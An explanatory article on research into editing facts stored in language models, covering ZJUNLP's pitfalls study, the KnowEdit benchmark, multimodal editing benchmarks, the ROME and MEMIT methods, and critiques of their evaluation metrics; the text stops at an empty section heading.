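# Yunzhi Yao and ZJUNLP's knowledge editing studies: KnowEdit, the pitfalls paper and multimodal editing

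## Yunzhi Yao, ZJUNLP and how facts in a language model are edited

Knowledge editing means changing a specific fact or behaviour in a trained language model while leaving the rest unchanged. A language model learns facts during training, from a fixed body of text, and stores them across billions of numbers called weights. No single weight holds the name of the British prime minister, so even one outdated fact is hard to correct.

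Yunzhi Yao worked on this problem in ZJUNLP, a research group at Zhejiang University in China. Three of the group's papers examine how well editing works and what it damages. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies edits that contradict or undo one another. It was released in October 2023 and presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023), published in December 2023 at EMNLP, a language processing conference, extends editing to models that answer questions about pictures. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), released as a preprint in January 2024, surveys the field and introduces KnowEdit, a benchmark it uses to compare eight methods.

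Yao co-wrote two of the three papers. On the pitfalls paper, Yao is third of six authors. On the KnowEdit paper, Yao is one of five equal first contributors among 22 authors. According to its contribution statement, Yao drafted the background, the account of editing methods and the applications, and wrote the experiments and analysis with Zekun Xi. The multimodal paper, by Cheng and colleagues, lists the same seven authors in its published EMNLP version and in the preprint last revised in April 2024, and Yao is not one of them. However, its metrics build on *Editing Large Language Models: Problems, Methods, and Opportunities*, an EMNLP 2023 paper with Yao as first author.

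Yunzhi Yao's earliest publications listed on dblp date from 2021. Since the KnowEdit paper, Yao has worked on knowledge circuits, the pathways inside a model that together produce a factual answer, and on using them to improve edits. The ACL Anthology also lists papers by Yao from 2025 and 2026 on steering, which adjusts a model's behaviour while it runs, and on memory systems for long conversations and videos.

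### Why edit at all

The obvious alternative to editing is to retrain the model. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that is still more likely to name Theresa May than Boris Johnson as prime minister. Retraining a large model takes too much computation to be worthwhile for correcting one name. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on the corrected example, takes little computation but tends to overfit. The model learns that particular sentence but fails on a rewording of it, and its answers to other questions start to change.

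A second alternative is to leave the model unchanged and give it a relevant document with each question. Zhang and colleagues object that retrieved passages often contain irrelevant material, which the model fails to separate from what it needs, and that retrieval gives no fine control over which piece of information changes. These complaints are fair but not decisive. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested methods that alter or extend a model's parameters, and they acknowledge that methods using outside information may be better at answering questions. The case for editing the weights is stronger when someone wants a change to remain in the model after it is shared, because a person who downloads the weights can leave an instruction or a document out of the input but can't remove an edit to the weights that way.

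### What counts as an edit, and as a good one

Li and colleagues write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Hamlet, written in, English). An edit replaces the object and keeps the other two:

$$e = (s, r, o \to o^*)$$

One of their examples is (Hamlet, written in, English → French). The new fact is deliberately false. Researchers often edit in falsehoods because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so if it answers "French" afterwards, the edit must be the reason.

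Suppose someone makes this edit with the question "In what language did Shakespeare write *Hamlet*?" Reliability is whether the edited model now answers that question with "French". Generalization, which Cheng and colleagues call generality, is whether it also answers "French" to a rewording such as "What is the original language of *Hamlet*?" Locality is whether unrelated answers stay the same, so the model should still answer "English" when asked about *Macbeth*. KnowEdit merges reliability and generalization into one score, edit success, and adds portability, which covers whether the model can reason with the new fact.

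Locality is the hardest of these to measure consistently, because the result depends on which unrelated questions the tester picks. A question about *Macbeth* is a demanding test of an edit to *Hamlet*, because the two facts share a relation and an original object, and a clumsy edit could easily change both. Mitchell and colleagues instead draw a random question, such as which team Messi plays for, and an edit about Shakespeare would have to be very destructive to change that answer. Scoring also varies. Zhang and colleagues check whether the model keeps its original answer, right or wrong, so a model that gave Italian as the language of *Don Quixote* before the edit passes if it still does. Other researchers check answers against the truth, so even an unedited model can score badly. Locality figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

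The three measures leave out questions that are neither rewordings of the edit nor clearly unrelated to it. For example, if a model has been edited to say that *Hamlet* was written in French, the right answer to what language Shakespeare wrote in is unclear. Much of the pitfalls study concerns cases of this kind.

### Three places to put a new fact

Zhang and colleagues sort 25 editing methods into three groups, which they liken to the recognition, association and mastery phases of human learning. The analogy adds little. In practice, the groups differ in where the new fact ends up: outside the model, in its intermediate computations, or in its weights.

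SERAC and in-context editing keep the new fact outside the model's weights, which don't change. SERAC stores edits in a memory and trains a classifier to detect whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a second, usually smaller model answers; otherwise the original model does. In-context editing is simpler. ICE, the version in the KnowEdit experiments, puts the words "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. A related method, IKE, instead retrieves worked examples, some showing the model when to adopt a new fact and others when to keep an old one.

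Methods in the next group merge the fact into the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes and passes to the next. GRACE keeps a codebook of stored vectors beside one layer. When an input matches an entry, GRACE replaces the layer's hidden state with the stored value; otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged. LoRA, a general fine-tuning technique also used for editing, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices. It multiplies the layer's input by both and adds the result to the layer's output. LoRA is close to the third group because adding $xW_{down}W_{up}$ to a layer that computes $xW$ gives the same result as changing the weights from $W$ to $W + W_{down}W_{up}$.

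MEND, ROME and MEMIT change the model's weights directly. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the gradient, the small weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected example would make. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix breaks down into vectors much smaller than the matrix. A small editor network turns these into a modified pair of vectors, which becomes the edit. The editor network learned by training on other edits, with an objective that rewarded the right answer to reworded questions and penalised any change on unrelated ones.

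ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs no such training. It is based on a theory about where models store facts, and its design explains several later results.

### ROME step by step

This kind of model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a hidden state for each token up through its layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied which parts matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

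Meng and colleagues ran the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the answer "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its clean value, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, they found an unexpected site of strong recovery in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The average effect there peaked at 6.6 percentage points for the feed-forward parts and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

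The edit follows from that picture. Say the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris.

1. **The layer as a store.** A feed-forward part contains two matrices. ROME treats the second, $W$, as a key-value store. A vector $k$ that stands for a subject goes in as the key, and $Wk$ comes out as the value, a vector that encodes what the model recalls about the subject. With all the stored keys lined up in a matrix $K$ and their values in $V$, the assumption is that $WK \approx V$.

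2. **The key.** To find the key for "Space Needle", ROME feeds the model short random texts that end in the name and records the vector that reaches $W$ at the last token. The average of these is $k_*$. The random openings keep the key from depending on any one context.

3. **The new value.** ROME then searches by gradient descent for a vector $v_*$ which, if the layer put it out at that point, would lead the model to say "Paris". A second term in the objective holds the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Needle changes city without ceasing to be a tower. So far no weight has changed.

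4. **The update.** What remains is to alter $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to the other pairs. This has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the target value $v_*$ and the value the layer currently gives for $k_*$. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C = KK^T$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, and its inverse reduces the change in directions that other subjects use heavily. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

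On a standard set of 10,000 question-answering edits, ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time in GPT-2 XL. But its key represents only the subject. ROME attaches "is in Paris" to the Space Needle but attaches nothing to Paris, so a question about the same fact that starts from Paris never matches the key. The pitfalls study tests reversed facts, among other things.

ROME inserts one fact at a time, in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once. MEMIT solves for all the new key-value pairs together, balancing errors on them against errors on the old ones, and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answers 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME, which applied the same edits one after another.

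### Teacher forcing and free generation

All these percentages depend on how the tester collects the answer. In normal use, a model generates one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens. Under teacher forcing, it predicts each token from the correct answer's earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a setup in which the model receives the question and the full correct answer together and makes all its predictions in a single pass.

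One question from Yang and colleagues is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the edit's target answer is "Horacio Coppola". For simplicity, each name can count as one token. If the edited model's first choice is "Hans" and it generates freely, it continues from "Hans", probably produces some other surname, and scores 0%. Under teacher forcing, the first token is still wrong, but the tester replaces it with "Horacio", which makes "Coppola" easy to predict. One of the two tokens matches, so the model scores 50% for an answer it would not have given on its own.

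The problem here comes from partial credit, because a model that gets every token right under teacher forcing will also produce them all in free generation if it always picks its most likely token. Teacher forcing also hides errors that come after the correct answer, because the test stops there. Yang and colleagues found edited models that gave the right name and then kept repeating it or added something false.

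Supplying the target tokens inflates scores more for some editing methods than for others. Yang and colleagues compared teacher forcing with free generation on Llama-3-8B, keeping the rest of the test the same and cutting answers to the target's length in both cases. With the bare question as input, ROME's reliability fell only slightly, from 98.5% under teacher forcing to 96.7% in free generation. When task instructions came before the question, as they often do in real use, ROME's reliability fell from 93.0% to 85.1%, and GRACE's from 41.2% to 3.6%.

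Yang and colleagues cite Yao's EMNLP 2023 paper as an example of teacher-forced evaluation. KnowEdit takes its accuracy measure for factual edits from the same paper, although Zhang and colleagues say their model generates its answers freely.

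## Conflicting and reversed edits in the pitfalls study

Reliability, generalization and locality each describe a single edit. But a model in use would accumulate edits over months, perhaps from people unaware of each other's changes, and some of those edits would involve the same facts. If one person records a marriage and another later records a different one, each edit can pass its own tests while the model's answers contradict each other.

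Li and colleagues built two datasets for such cases. ConflictEdit contains pairs of edits in which the second should override something the first put in place, while in RoundEdit the second edit reverses the first. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and each dataset has about 5,000 cases in two equal parts. They used both datasets to test fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, leaving out methods that keep the original weights unchanged.

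### Two ways to create a conflict

A reverse edit changes a relationship first in one direction and then in the other. For example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The second edit should also replace (Marie, husband, Jacques) with (Maurice, husband, Jacques). But the model can correctly output Maurice as Jacques's wife and still output Jacques as Marie's husband. Li and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency knowledge conflict.

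A composite edit consists of two edits linked by a third fact, which Li and colleagues call the tied fact. The model already contains this fact, and neither edit is meant to change it. In one example, the tied fact is that *Hamlet* is a notable work by Shakespeare. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. *Hamlet* should now be in German, by the rule that a work is in its author's language.

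That rule is weaker than the one about marriage, because an author can write in two languages. Li and colleagues assume that the later edit overrides the earlier one, but someone could reasonably still believe that *Hamlet* was written in French after the second edit. A failure on a composite edit is therefore less clearly an error than a failure on a reverse edit.

### How the study scores a conflict

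The conflict score is the percentage of pairs for which the model, after both edits, assigns a higher probability to the new fact, $k_n$, than to the old one, $k_o$. Li and colleagues calculate it in two ways. The explicit score uses the probability of the new fact from the second edit itself, here "Maurice" as Jacques's wife. The implicit score uses the probability of the fact that follows from it, "Jacques" as Maurice's husband. Both scores compare that probability with the probability of "Jacques" as Marie's husband. The implicit score is harder to do well on, because a model can do well on the explicit score just by learning the second edit.

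Conflict magnitude measures how much of the old fact's probability the second edit removes:

$$CM = \frac{p_{\text{mid}}(k_o) - p_{\text{after}}(k_o)}{p_{\text{mid}}(k_o)}$$

Here $p_{\text{mid}}$ is the probability after the first edit and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability after both. If the old fact's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the magnitude is 75%. A value of zero means that the second edit did not change the old fact's probability, and a negative value means that the probability rose. Tied fact damage is the same calculation for the tied fact, where a high value is bad because the edits should have preserved that fact.

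These are the results for GPT-J, in percent. The first column comes from a simpler comparison test, in which both edits change the answer to the same question.

| Method | Same question: magnitude | Reverse: implicit score | Reverse: magnitude | Composite: implicit score | Composite: magnitude | Tied fact damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.90 | 4.16 | 97.20 | 88.92 | 88.98 | 89.97 |
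| MEND | 82.41 | 6.40 | 60.72 | 73.52 | 63.99 | 42.95 |
| ROME | 94.25 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 29.24 | 39.27 | 81.02 |
| MEMIT | 88.91 | 0.00 | -1.18 | 49.28 | 28.78 | 64.51 |

No method passes the reverse test. With ROME and MEMIT, the old marriage keeps practically all its probability, and the implied new one never becomes more probable than the old one. Li and colleagues write in their discussion that MEND and MEMIT retain the old fact, but in their own figures the methods that retain it are ROME and MEMIT, while MEND removes 60.72% of the old fact's probability.

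Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the old marriage but rarely puts the new one in its place. On composite edits, it removes 88.98% of the probability of the fact it should override and 89.97% of the probability of the fact it should keep. Li and colleagues set no limit on how far fine-tuning could move the weights, so a high conflict magnitude could reflect general damage rather than successful removal of the old fact.

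### Why methods keyed to the subject fail

ROME and MEMIT reliably replace an earlier edit when both edits concern the same question, as the first column shows. They handle reverse edits poorly because they store each fact under its subject. The first edit changes what the layer returns for Marie, and the second changes what it returns for Jacques. Marie's entry still leads to Jacques, and Maurice's entry is unchanged.

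The explicit scores fit this account. ROME gets 56.84% on reverse edits in GPT-J, which is close to chance and roughly what one would expect from comparing two facts that ROME inserted separately and that both have a high probability.

Damage to the tied fact probably has a related cause. Shakespeare is the subject of both the second edit and the tied fact, so an update to his entry can easily disturb what the model recalls about his works. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports a similar effect in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. With ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET, the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit shared its subject than when it didn't.

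The composite magnitudes are harder to explain, because ROME's second edit removes 39.27% of the old fact's probability even though *Hamlet* and Shakespeare have different keys. Shared names may be part of the reason. One composite pair in the dataset edits Mary Leakey's spouse and then Philip Leakey's father. ROME takes its key from the last token of a name, so the keys for the two Leakeys could be quite similar.

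A model can fail in reverse after a single edit. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, made single edits such as changing Paris from the capital of France to the capital of England, then asked for the capital of England. After edits with AlphaEdit, a later method that also changes weights directly, LLaMA-3 8B recalled 98.45% of facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in reverse. "Conflict" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the reverse results, since the two edits mostly don't interact. IKE, which edits through the prompt, reached 51.78% in reverse on the same model.

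In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to switch off a small share of the weights in an edited layer. In GPT2-XL, switching off 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of ROME edits not used to train the mask. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact without erasing it, and that this is why the changes don't spread to related facts.

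### Writing the consequences in

Li and colleagues suggested using logical rules or a knowledge graph, a database of linked fact triples, to detect conflicts before editing. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024), which Yao coauthored, presents a prototype that does this with a knowledge graph kept alongside the model. When a request involves a reversible relation, OneEdit adds the inverse fact and edits both facts into the model. After the first edit in the marriage example, the graph would hold both (Marie, husband, Jacques) and (Jacques, wife, Marie). A request to make Maurice the wife of Jacques would conflict with the second triple, so OneEdit would remove the outdated edit before making the new one.

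On GPT-J and a dataset about American politicians, MEMIT scored 0.581 out of 1 on reversed questions when used alone and 0.957 when used within OneEdit, but locality fell from 0.997 to 0.947. In a second test, two users edited the same fact in turn, each giving a different answer. Here OneEdit raised the score on reversed questions from 0.156 to 0.849 but lowered reliability from 0.998 to 0.833.

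The gain is real, but it shows little about whether models can infer consequences themselves, because OneEdit writes the reversed fact in directly. OneEdit also depends on a graph that contains the relevant entities and a small language model that correctly turns each request into a triple. Zhang, Xi and colleagues tested it on two datasets they built from about 500 entities, not on ConflictEdit. MEMIT alone scored 0.581 in their evaluation but 0.00 on ConflictEdit's implicit score, so the two evaluations measure different things.

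Consequences that depend on a third fact are harder to list in advance. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted rules from a knowledge graph and had a language model write questions from them. For example, after an edit that makes the actress Valerie Hobson an Australian citizen, a question might ask for her husband's nationality. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the expected answer. GPT2-large scored 24.58 on the edited facts and 0.45 on the related questions after fine-tuning, compared with 10.23 and 6.08 after editing with ROME.

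These results agree with the pitfalls study but support it only weakly. ROME's best score on facts it had just edited was 16.36, whereas in other tests it inserts nearly every fact, so something in the setup limited its score. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.34 on the edited facts and 14.26 on the related ones, and successful edits can hardly explain the higher score. Some of the questions also have little to do with their rules. One asks for Carl Sagan's occupation on the basis of a rule about thumbnail images. Another rule assumes that a husband shares his wife's nationality, which isn't always true.

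### The edit-and-restore test

The other half of the pitfalls study concerns questions with several correct answers. For example, the journalist Uri Avnery received the Sokolov Award, the Right Livelihood Award, the Blue Planet Award, the Carl von Ossietzky Prize and the Bruno Kreisky Award. An edit trains the model towards one answer and may make it less likely to give the others. Li and colleagues call this effect knowledge distortion if it remains after the edit is reversed.

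After a single false edit, it isn't obvious what the other probabilities should be. Li and colleagues therefore make a false edit and then reverse it. They replace the Sokolov Award with a false answer, Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic, and then change it back. The model should now treat all five awards at least as well as it did at the start, so the original model can serve as the standard.

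RoundEdit has an easy and a hard split. In the easy split, the answer being restored is close in meaning to the other correct answers, so raising its probability tends to raise theirs too. For example, the places where James J. Lovelace studied are all colleges or universities. In the hard split, the restored answer is further in meaning from the others, as with Avnery's awards.

The ignore rate is the share of the other correct answers that become less probable:

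$$IR = \frac{1}{|Obj| - 1} \sum_{o \neq o_1} \mathbb{1}\{p_{\text{before}}(o) > p_{\text{after}}(o)\}$$

$Obj$ is the set of correct answers, and $o_1$ is the answer that the second edit restores. The term inside the sum is 1 if an answer lost probability and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the share of test cases with an ignore rate above 50%.

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Award | Before | After both edits | Counts as ignored? |
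|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov Award (restored) | 0.100 | 0.600 | Left out |
| Right Livelihood Award | 0.080 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Blue Planet Award | 0.030 | 0.029 | Yes |
| Carl von Ossietzky Prize | 0.040 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Bruno Kreisky Award | 0.020 | 0.025 | No |

Three of the four other awards lost probability, so the ignore rate is 75%. The case counts as a failure because this is above 50%. If three more cases had ignore rates of 100%, 50% and 25%, two of the four cases would be failures, and the failure rate would be 50%.

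On GPT-J, ROME's ignore rate was 67.35% on the easy split and 78.98% on the hard one, with failure rates of 65.56% and 77.60%. MEMIT did somewhat better, with ignore rates of 56.91% and 72.03%. Fine-tuning and MEND did worse, with rates between 87% and 98% that differed little between the splits. Li and colleagues take the gap between splits for ROME and MEMIT as a sign that these methods' edits carry over to answers with similar meanings.

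### How much damage an ignore rate shows

The ignore rate counts any fall in probability, however small. In the invented example, the Blue Planet Award's probability fell from 0.030 to 0.029, and this counted as much as the Right Livelihood Award losing three quarters of its probability. If the Blue Planet Award had risen by 0.001 instead, the ignore rate would have been 50% and the case would have passed. Small random changes, as likely to go up as down, would also average about 50%, so ROME's 67.35% is less alarming than it looks.

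Li and colleagues also report distortion, a measure that does take the size of changes into account. It compares how the model divides its probability among the correct answers before and after the two edits. ROME's distortion rises from 6.91 on the easy split to 13.95 on the hard one, which suggests that the extra damage on the hard split consists of more than tiny falls in probability. But distortion also includes the restored answer, so it rises if the model only becomes more confident in that answer.

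In *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of editing's side effects, Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested SERAC and IKE, which leave the original model's weights unchanged, on both of the study's datasets. SERAC had an ignore rate of 99.62% on RoundEdit but a distortion of only 3.78. The probabilities of the correct answers may have fallen very slightly, or they may all have fallen a long way together. The two figures can't show which happened, because the ignore rate doesn't measure the size of a fall and distortion doesn't detect a fall that affects every correct answer in proportion.

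IKE's ignore rate was 73.53%, in the same range as ROME's and MEMIT's. IKE changes only the prompt, so removing it fully restores the original model. A high ignore rate therefore doesn't by itself show lasting damage.

On ConflictEdit, neither SERAC nor IKE reduced the old fact's probability in reverse edits, which suggests that leaving the model's weights unchanged is not enough to resolve a conflict. The survey by Hsueh and colleagues is less useful for ranking these methods against the older ones. They name GPT-J as their model, but nearly all the conflict figures they reprint for fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT match the pitfalls study's results for GPT2-XL.

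Li and colleagues describe the damage to the model as potentially irreversible, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The edit-and-restore test shows that anyone who has lost the original weights can't count on getting the same model back by editing the old answer in again. Editing a fact back is a second edit, with side effects of its own. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, used this kind of re-editing as a baseline for removing some edits while keeping others. In one test with ROME on GPT2-XL, the model's answers stayed the same for 85% of the edits they meant to keep. OneEdit instead stores the weight change from each edit and can subtract it later, which restores the original model exactly if nobody has changed the weights in the meantime.

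### Multi-Label Edit

Li and colleagues propose Multi-Label Edit as a remedy, which has MEMIT insert three correct answers together instead of one. With GPT-J on the hard split, it cut the ignore rate from 72.03% to 3.84%. Part of that drop follows from the design, because the edit itself inserts at least two of the answers that the ignore rate checks.

Success, the share of cases in which the edit's target becomes more probable than the answer it replaces, fell from 99.72% to 80.34%. It fell less elsewhere, from 99.52% to 93.96% on GPT-J's easy split and from 88.12% to 86.64% on GPT2-XL's hard split. The larger obstacle is that someone must know the other correct answers in advance. Li and colleagues could take them from Wikidata because they had built the dataset from it, but a person correcting one of Avnery's awards would first have to look up the others.

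## Editing models that answer questions about images

The pitfalls study edited text-only models. A model that also answers questions about pictures has more parts, and a wrong answer can come from any of them. In a ZJUNLP paper that does not list Yao as an author, Cheng and colleagues tested whether editing methods designed for text can correct such a model.

One of the two models they edited was BLIP-2, which has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connecting module called the Q-Former condenses them, and a language model processes the result together with the question. According to *BLIP-2* (2023), the Q-Former passes on 32 vectors, whatever the picture's resolution. Its developers trained the Q-Former to link an existing image encoder to an existing language model, without changing either.

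The multimodal paper opens with an example in which a model calls a barrier in a picture a ladder. The encoder may have missed whatever distinguishes the two, the Q-Former may have lost it in condensing the picture, or the language model may have received adequate vectors and still produced the wrong word. The answer alone doesn't show which fault occurred. Editing the language model to say "barrier" may compensate for a fault elsewhere, and the model could go on misidentifying barriers in other pictures.

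### What MMEdit measures

Cheng and colleagues built MMEdit, a benchmark with two tasks, answering questions about images and writing captions. The question-answering task has 6,346 training items and 2,093 test items, and the captioning task has 2,849 and 1,000. They drew both from existing datasets, choosing items that the model had handled badly. The edits therefore correct real mistakes, unlike the deliberately false edits in the pitfalls study.

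With pictures involved, generalization and locality each need two versions:

- **Text generalization** is whether the new answer survives a rewording of the question, with the picture unchanged. A language model wrote the rewordings for the question-answering task, and the captioning task used 20 handwritten prompts.
- **Image generalization** is whether the new answer survives a change of picture, with the question unchanged. The image generator Stable Diffusion made the new pictures from captions of the originals.
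- **Text locality** is whether the model keeps its answers to unrelated questions that come without a picture.
- **Image locality**, which the paper calls multimodal locality, is whether it keeps its answers to unrelated questions about other pictures.

The generated pictures are a weak point. One of the paper's examples asks how many skyscrapers a picture shows. A caption rarely gives that number, so the generated picture could easily show a different number, and a model that counted correctly would then fail the test.

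### Reliable edits that change other answers

These are the results for BLIP-2, in percent, from the April 2024 revision of the paper. An answer counts toward reliability and text generalization only if it exactly matches the target. Knowledge Editor, like MEND, trains a separate network to predict the weight change.

| Method | Questions: reliability | Questions: text generalization | Questions: text locality | Questions: image locality | Captions: reliability | Captions: image locality |
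|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the Q-Former | 60.56 | 49.79 | 100.00 | 8.47 | 18.94 | 8.40 |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 57.66 | 46.70 | 21.67 | 3.06 | 16.60 | 7.12 |
| Knowledge Editor | 85.28 | 84.23 | 90.31 | 52.48 | 0.30 | 49.52 |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 99.71 | 91.59 | 48.79 | 2.53 | 93.80 | 2.95 |
| SERAC | 99.90 | 99.90 | 100.00 | 2.91 | 98.90 | 7.52 |
| MEND | 98.51 | 97.51 | 99.94 | 96.65 | 80.00 | 70.84 |

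SERAC and in-context editing almost always produce the new answer, but they also change nearly every answer about unrelated pictures. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to neither method constraining image locality. SERAC's perfect text locality suggests a more specific cause, which is that its classifier seems to have mostly detected whether a question came with a picture rather than whether it concerned a stored edit.

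MEND largely avoids this trade-off on question answering, probably because its training penalises changes to unrelated answers. The extent depends on the version of the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took some of the comparison figures in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* from the multimodal paper. They list MEND at 92.60% reliability but only 65.15% image locality for the same model and task, figures that may come from an earlier version of those results.

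Captioning is harder for MEND. Its reliability falls to 80.00%, partly because a caption has many more tokens than a short answer and one wrong token spoils an exact match. Measured by the share of correct tokens, MEND still scores 96.11%. Caption length doesn't explain the fall in image locality to 70.84%, because the unrelated questions come from the same dataset in both tasks.

Cheng and colleagues write that all the editing methods beat fine-tuning on reliability, but in their table Knowledge Editor scored 0.30% on BLIP-2's captions, while fine-tuning the Q-Former scored 18.94%. Knowledge Editor also scored lower when counting correct tokens, at 50.52% against 79.30%.

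Question-answering results were similar for the other model, MiniGPT-4. SERAC reached 99.90% reliability and 5.52% image locality, while MEND reached 96.20% and 81.08%. The study edited only two models, both with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a limit that Cheng and colleagues attribute to their computing resources.

### Whether the vision part is harder to edit

Cheng and colleagues also applied the same methods to different parts of each model. MEND got 99.4% of tokens correct when it edited BLIP-2's language model and 65.2% when it edited what they call the vision module. This module was the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and, in MiniGPT-4, the layer that connects the picture's vectors to the language model, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the methods edit an image encoder.

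They conjecture that editing the vision module has less effect because it only alters what the language model receives, whereas an edit to the language model's last layer acts directly on the output. They add that the model may store facts about pictures and facts from text in separate parameters, and that the language model has far more parameters. They ran no experiment to separate these possibilities.

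Results from Chen and colleagues count against the first part of the conjecture. They trained an adapter, a small added network, to alter the vectors representing the picture as they pass through BLIP-2's language model. The adapter worked best at layer 19, with 98.83% reliability and 92.30% image locality on MMEdit's questions, but reliability was still 95.10% at layer 0, where the picture enters the language model. So changing the language model's input can be enough to change its answer. But the adapter is a different method from MEND and draws on the edited example directly, so the result doesn't show that MEND should have done better on the Q-Former.

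In *DualEdit*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared editing the picture's vectors with editing the question's vectors inside LLaVA-1.5, another model of this type. Across four middle layers, reliability was about 96% for the picture's vectors and 98% for the question's. Editing the picture's vectors also left answers to text-only questions unchanged, while editing the question's vectors reduced text locality to between 85% and 92%. The two-point gap in reliability is much smaller than the 34-point gap in the multimodal paper. The difficulty in 2023 may have come from editing the Q-Former with those particular methods, rather than from editing visual information in general.

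The parts still differ in how well edits to them generalize. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught newer models to recognise things they had got wrong, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. They then tested each edit on a photograph of a different example of the same thing, whereas MMEdit used generated pictures. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning the connecting module gave the right answer for 98.5% of the edited pictures but only 25.1% of the new ones. Fine-tuning the last language layer gave the right answer for 100% of the edited pictures and 63.4% of the new ones. The number of parameters can't explain this gap, because fine-tuning adjusted 27 million in the connecting module and 25 million in the language layer. Results for the 8-billion-parameter version and for Gemma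 3 followed the same pattern.

Nikandrou and colleagues also tested portability, which MMEdit leaves out. For example, after an edit taught a model to name a nadaswaram, they asked it in which region people commonly play "this wind instrument" at weddings. Across all methods and models, portability scores lay between 7% and 28%. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since the smaller Qwen3-VL answered only 32.4% of such questions correctly even when the text named the thing. But the edits hardly changed the scores. In a sample of answers they examined, most were the same as before the edit, and among the rest there were about as many improvements as new errors.

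### MMKE-Bench

Most of MMEdit's targets are a few words long. *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead has 2,940 edits written as descriptions and paired with pictures, using 8,363 images in total. Some edits concern people or objects, some concern subjects such as a referee's gestures, and others contain personal information about a user's pets or favourite singers. For example, one edit changes both the gesture that signals offside in football and the place where play restarts. A reliability question is then about one detail, such as where play restarts. For a portability question, the model might be shown two referees side by side and have to give the shirt colour of the one signalling offside.

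Du and colleagues tested BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two of which had also been tested on MMEdit. The scores were far lower than on MMEdit. Counting correct tokens in both cases, MEND's average reliability on questions about pictures was 30.14% for BLIP-2, compared with 99.40% on MMEdit. The tasks differ too much for this gap to directly measure how much MMEdit overstates the methods' abilities. Still, the ability to make a model answer "barrier" evidently doesn't mean a method can reliably teach it what a gesture means.

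In-context editing was again the most reliable method, at 61.54% for LLaVA-1.5, and again had poor image locality, at 18.60%. SERAC reversed its earlier pattern, with 99.68% image locality and 33.76% reliability. It seems to have rarely applied its edits, which would explain why it left unrelated answers unchanged. SERAC scored 35.65% on text-only reliability questions, while fine-tuning only the connecting module scored 35.68%. That fine-tuning can't affect a question without a picture, so its score is in effect that of the unedited model. Du and colleagues instead suggest that SERAC preserves unrelated answers because it retrieves the right edits.

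No method did well on portability. The best average for LLaVA-1.5 was 33.42%, from in-context editing, and fine-tuning the last language layer scored 22.94%.

### Models that write out their reasoning

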